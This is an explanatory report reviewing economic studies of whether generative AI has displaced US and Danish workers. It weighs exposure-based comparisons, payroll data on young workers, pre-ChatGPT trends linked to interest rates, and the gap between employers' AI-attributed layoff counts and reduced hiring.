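Researchers can't observe what the labor market would have looked like without AI. Most instead rank occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do or speed up, then compare employment in the most and least exposed occupations before and after AI tools spread. For example, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models could affect about 7% of the tasks in construction and 74% in computer and mathematical occupations.

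A gap between the two groups measures displacement only under certain conditions:

- The groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. Exposed occupations are mostly office jobs, so anything else that hurts office work can look like an effect of AI.
- The exposure scores match where employers really use AI. If they don't, each group mixes affected and unaffected jobs, and the gap will usually be too small.
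- Displaced workers don't move from one group to the other. A programmer who becomes an electrician lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the other, so the gap counts one lost job twice.
- The effect has a known starting date. Most studies use November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but models were already improving before then, and employers may hire according to what they expect AI to do later.

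Other researchers compare companies that adopt AI with companies that don't. This captures actual use, but thriving companies may adopt AI sooner and would have hired more anyway. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites a study that linked companies' adoption of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot to more entry-level hiring. The assistant may have made junior programmers more useful, or growing companies may have been more likely to buy it.

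### Studies that find little or no effect

The Budget Lab at Yale tracks AI's effects with the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Its first report examined how the share of workers in each occupation changed over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should have been working in the occupations most at risk. The lab's researchers instead found a stable labor market, as they wrote in *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, published by Brookings.

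The lab has since compared exposed occupations with a weighted mix of less exposed ones. In its update of 14 October 2026, it found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the occupational mix had not clearly followed AI's arrival either.

Danish data offer a more direct test because researchers could link surveys about chatbot use to government records of pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* used surveys from late 2023 and 2024 of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations. The latest version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, rules out effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Employers had reorganized tasks, and some workers who used chatbots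 had moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to change average earnings.

Danish users reported saving about 3% of their working time, which is more than the 2% limit, so employers can't have cut their hours by the full amount saved. Employment of young Danes in exposed jobs did decline, but Meng and Chen point out that the decline was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. This is fairly strong evidence that something other than chatbots caused it. However, the study covers only the first two years, when the tools were much weaker than those of 2026.

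Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used US household survey data up to August 2026 to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They found no spike in unemployment, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. The result held when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

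An unemployment rate can miss some of the harm, though, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café still counts as employed.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records suit that problem better because they include job titles. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which handles pay for about one in six US workers. The paper follows a fixed set of employers from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month, and divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

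From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study had headline figures of 13% and then 16%, but those were adjusted for changes at each employer, so they can't be compared with the 19%.

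More experienced workers had no similar gap. Total employment at these companies rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large loss among them hardly affects the total. This is partly why the study's results are consistent with the Budget Lab's finding of no widespread displacement.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of requests to its Claude models, which distinguish between asking Claude to do a task and asking for help with it. The decline among young workers was concentrated in occupations where people mostly had Claude do the task. Interest rates or the end of pandemic hiring would not obviously produce that pattern, so it is some of the best evidence that AI played a part.

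The researchers tested other explanations. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed, at employers the researchers could follow from 2018.

| Occupational differences taken into account | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
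| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Controlling for education halves the gap, and with all three controls the gap is no longer statistically significant. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt educated young workers, in which case the smaller gap is closer to AI's effect. But language models are especially good at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach. If that is why graduates' jobs are exposed, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect.

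The 19% also can't be applied to the whole country. For 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13% in the ADP sample but a statistically insignificant 2% in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The gaps were similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23% and 21%. The results differ for education, health care and public administration, where the government survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Some young people whom ADP's clients didn't hire may have found similar work at hospitals, schools and government offices, although changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain part of the difference.

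Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau used government data on industries rather than occupations and also found a relative decline, of 12.4% among workers aged 22 to 24 by mid-2025. Meng and Chen report that he attributed up to a quarter of the decline to monetary policy.

### Whether the decline began before ChatGPT

The most serious objection to blaming AI is that jobs exposed to it were already weakening before ChatGPT's release. Frank and colleagues made this case in a January 2026 paper, revised in October. They used monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate how likely workers in each occupation and state were to be claiming benefits. Workers in exposed occupations are normally much less likely to claim than others. That gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before the release, and the risk in exposed occupations then leveled off instead of rising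 faster.

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November. Frank and colleagues found a large and highly significant effect after the release when they left interest rates out, but the post-release period explained almost nothing more once they let exposed occupations respond differently to interest rates. A researcher who only compared the years before and after the release could therefore mistake the effect of interest rates for an effect of AI.

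The study also covered more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated in 2021 or later entered jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier graduates, and these gaps too had opened before late 2022.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed occupations were on a different path before ChatGPT. In their data, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall undid the pandemic boom, which was over by about November 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–19 level.

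Much of the evidence can be reconciled. The weakening that Frank and colleagues found in early 2022 may have been the end of the pandemic boom, and something else may have driven the later decline. The two studies also measure different groups. Benefit claims come from people who have lost a job and often exclude new graduates looking for their first, while the gap in the ADP data comes from hiring.

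The LinkedIn evidence is harder to reconcile, since it concerns new graduates and also begins too early. A companion study by Meng and Chen found similar declines among young workers in exposed jobs during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, so a weak job market can evidently produce the pattern without AI. But the gap in the ADP data kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked and while total employment was growing. AI probably explains some of the widening since 2023, and much less of the fall before then.

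There are also hints of layoffs in the states where technology companies are concentrated. Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk in computer and mathematical occupations rose after ChatGPT's release in a few states, including California and Washington. A separate study of Californian unemployment claims, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. Given Challenger's count, one would expect layoffs in these states, and a national average could easily hide them.

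### How much displacement the null results rule out

A study that finds no effect may be too imprecise to detect one. To address this, Meng and Chen checked whether their data could rule out "full conversion", an extreme case in which employers turn all the time that AI saves into lower employment.

Even full conversion would have had a small effect, because people still used AI for little of their work. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Meng and Chen assume that employment in each occupation responds in proportion to AI use:

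change in log employment = −*q* × share of working hours that use AI

Here *q* is the employment lost per unit of AI time. For the dates in question, each hour of AI use saved about 0.36 hours, so *q* is 0.36 under full conversion. They then made their own estimate from the household survey, modeled on the Budget Lab's comparison:

1. From early 2022 to early 2026, employment in exposed occupations grew about 1.3% more than in less exposed ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.0% to +7.6%.
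2. The worst case in that interval, a relative loss of 5.0%, corresponds to a *q* of 0.39.
3. Since 0.39 is greater than 0.36, the data can't exclude full conversion.

Full conversion would have meant a relative employment loss of about 4.6% (5.0% × 0.36 ÷ 0.39), which is just inside the interval.

The result is very close, and Meng and Chen made several of the choices behind it after seeing the relevant results. One version of their calculation excluded full conversion until they increased the number of random simulations from 499 to almost 2 million. A slightly more precise survey might settle whether full conversion can be excluded. Their best estimate is still that exposed occupations did a little better than others, so the calculation gives no evidence of displacement.

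The null results do count against much larger losses. If AI had eliminated a tenth of the jobs in exposed occupations, for example, the household survey should have detected it. This matters because losses could exceed those under full conversion, which counts only time saved by people who use AI at work and leaves out, for example, a chatbot that answers customers without an employee's involvement.

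Comparisons between occupations can also miss changes within them, such as the rewritten job descriptions that Wang and colleagues measured. If a bank keeps all its analysts but gives them different work, a study of employment finds no effect. Wang and colleagues also found that employers adjusted senior postings earlier, which complicates the idea that AI affects only junior jobs.

### What economists said around the Challenger reports

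Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, took the firmest position, saying he saw "zero evidence of job losses because of AI" and pointing to ADP's monthly employment report, according to The Executive Brief's *AI now drives 40% of layoffs as 2026 cuts surge past 2025* (2026). His view is compatible with Sam Altman's remark about AI washing, in which Altman doubted some employers' explanations for job cuts, although the article presented the two as opposites.

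The ADP report is good evidence against a collapse in total employment. It can't rule out job losses from AI, because growth elsewhere can offset losses in a few occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found their gap among young workers in ADP's own payroll records. Sløk's "zero evidence" was therefore too strong, although he was right that there was no sign of widespread losses.

Ed Yardeni, by contrast, leaned towards seeing displacement, citing the rise in layoffs in professional and business services. His figure has the advantage of measuring actual layoffs, but he compared the sector only with its own past. Without a comparison to a sector less exposed to AI, the increase could have had many causes.

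Elena Magrini of Lightcast said that labor data did not support stories of AI replacing workers en masse. This is the most defensible claim because it is consistent with all the main studies, including the one that found job losses among young workers, and it does not rule out that AI has reduced hiring.

According to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, November 2026), Goldman Sachs reached a similar conclusion about 2026 but considered the wave of layoffs delayed and expected the "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year.

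### The count beside total employment

The 49,135 job cuts that employers attributed to AI from January to April 2026 would have been far too few for these studies to detect, even if employers had carried out all of them and AI had caused every one.

The table compares the count with three larger totals. The number of white-collar jobs comes from Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The overcount is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' preliminary correction to its payroll survey. American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026) describes this correction as smaller than the historical average.

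| Total | Size | 49,135 as a percentage of it |
|---|---|---|
| US payroll jobs | About 160 million | 0.03% |
| White-collar jobs | About 31.9 million | 0.15% |
| Overcount of payroll jobs in the year to March 2026 | 79,000 | 62% |

The household survey is even less precise. Meng and Chen's confidence interval extends about 6.3 percentage points on either side of their estimate. If white-collar jobs are a rough stand-in for exposed occupations, 6.3% of them is about 2 million jobs. That is 41 times the AI-attributed cuts from January to April and 14 times the 142,393 from January to November.

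The Budget Lab found no effect in national data, but that doesn't refute the Challenger count. The lab would almost certainly have found none even if employers had told the truth about every job cut they attributed to AI. National data can refute only a much bigger claim, such as that AI is already eliminating millions of jobs.

Challenger's count can't establish displacement either, even if every stated reason is true, because it leaves out hiring and decisions not to hire. If technology companies dismissed 1,000 programmers because of AI, and banks and hospitals hired 1,000 in the same month, Challenger would count 1,000 AI-attributed cuts, although as many programmers would be working as before. It would also miss any jobs that companies left unfilled because of AI. If 1,000 companies each decided not to fill one programming job, the count would stay the same, but 1,000 fewer people would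 be employed than otherwise.

### Jobs that employers never filled

The second case seems closer to what has happened to young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that since 2022 the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs had fallen at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. If employers had been dismissing young workers because of AI, that rate should have risen in the most exposed occupations. A gap in hiring between the two groups of occupations did open after 2022.

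Small changes in hiring can outweigh the cuts attributed to AI. If AI had reduced April's 5.1 million hires by 1%, over 50,000 fewer people would have found jobs that month, more than all the cuts attributed to AI from January to April.

The newest estimate of missing jobs is far larger. In November 2026, researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, calculated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had followed its 2005–19 trend. The researchers, quoted by Irwin and Brown, said the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

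The 1.5 million shortfall compares employment with an old trend rather than with a group less exposed to AI, so it is not an estimate of AI's effect. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring as other possible causes. But if AI accounted for even a tenth of the shortfall, that would be 150,000 jobs, about three times the cuts attributed to AI from January to April.

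They found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average, while that share hardly changed in the broader economy. Monthly figures on postings fluctuate much more. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) put the gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations at 40% in July and 29% in September.

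A general hiring slump could explain some of this without AI. Hiring has slowed since 2022 for workers of all ages, in both more and less exposed occupations. Young people suffer most when employers stop hiring, because they don't yet have jobs to keep. Exposed occupations may suffer more because they often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, which suggests this isn't the whole explanation. But the sample of 18- to 21-year-olds is small and its figures are volatile.

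Reduced hiring is harder to trace to AI than layoffs are, because employers rarely have to explain why they didn't advertise a job. It may still matter more than layoffs, because people who aren't hired miss the chance to learn a trade. Many of them have never worked in the field and may not qualify for unemployment benefits, so they can be missing from the official claims figures as well as from Challenger's count.
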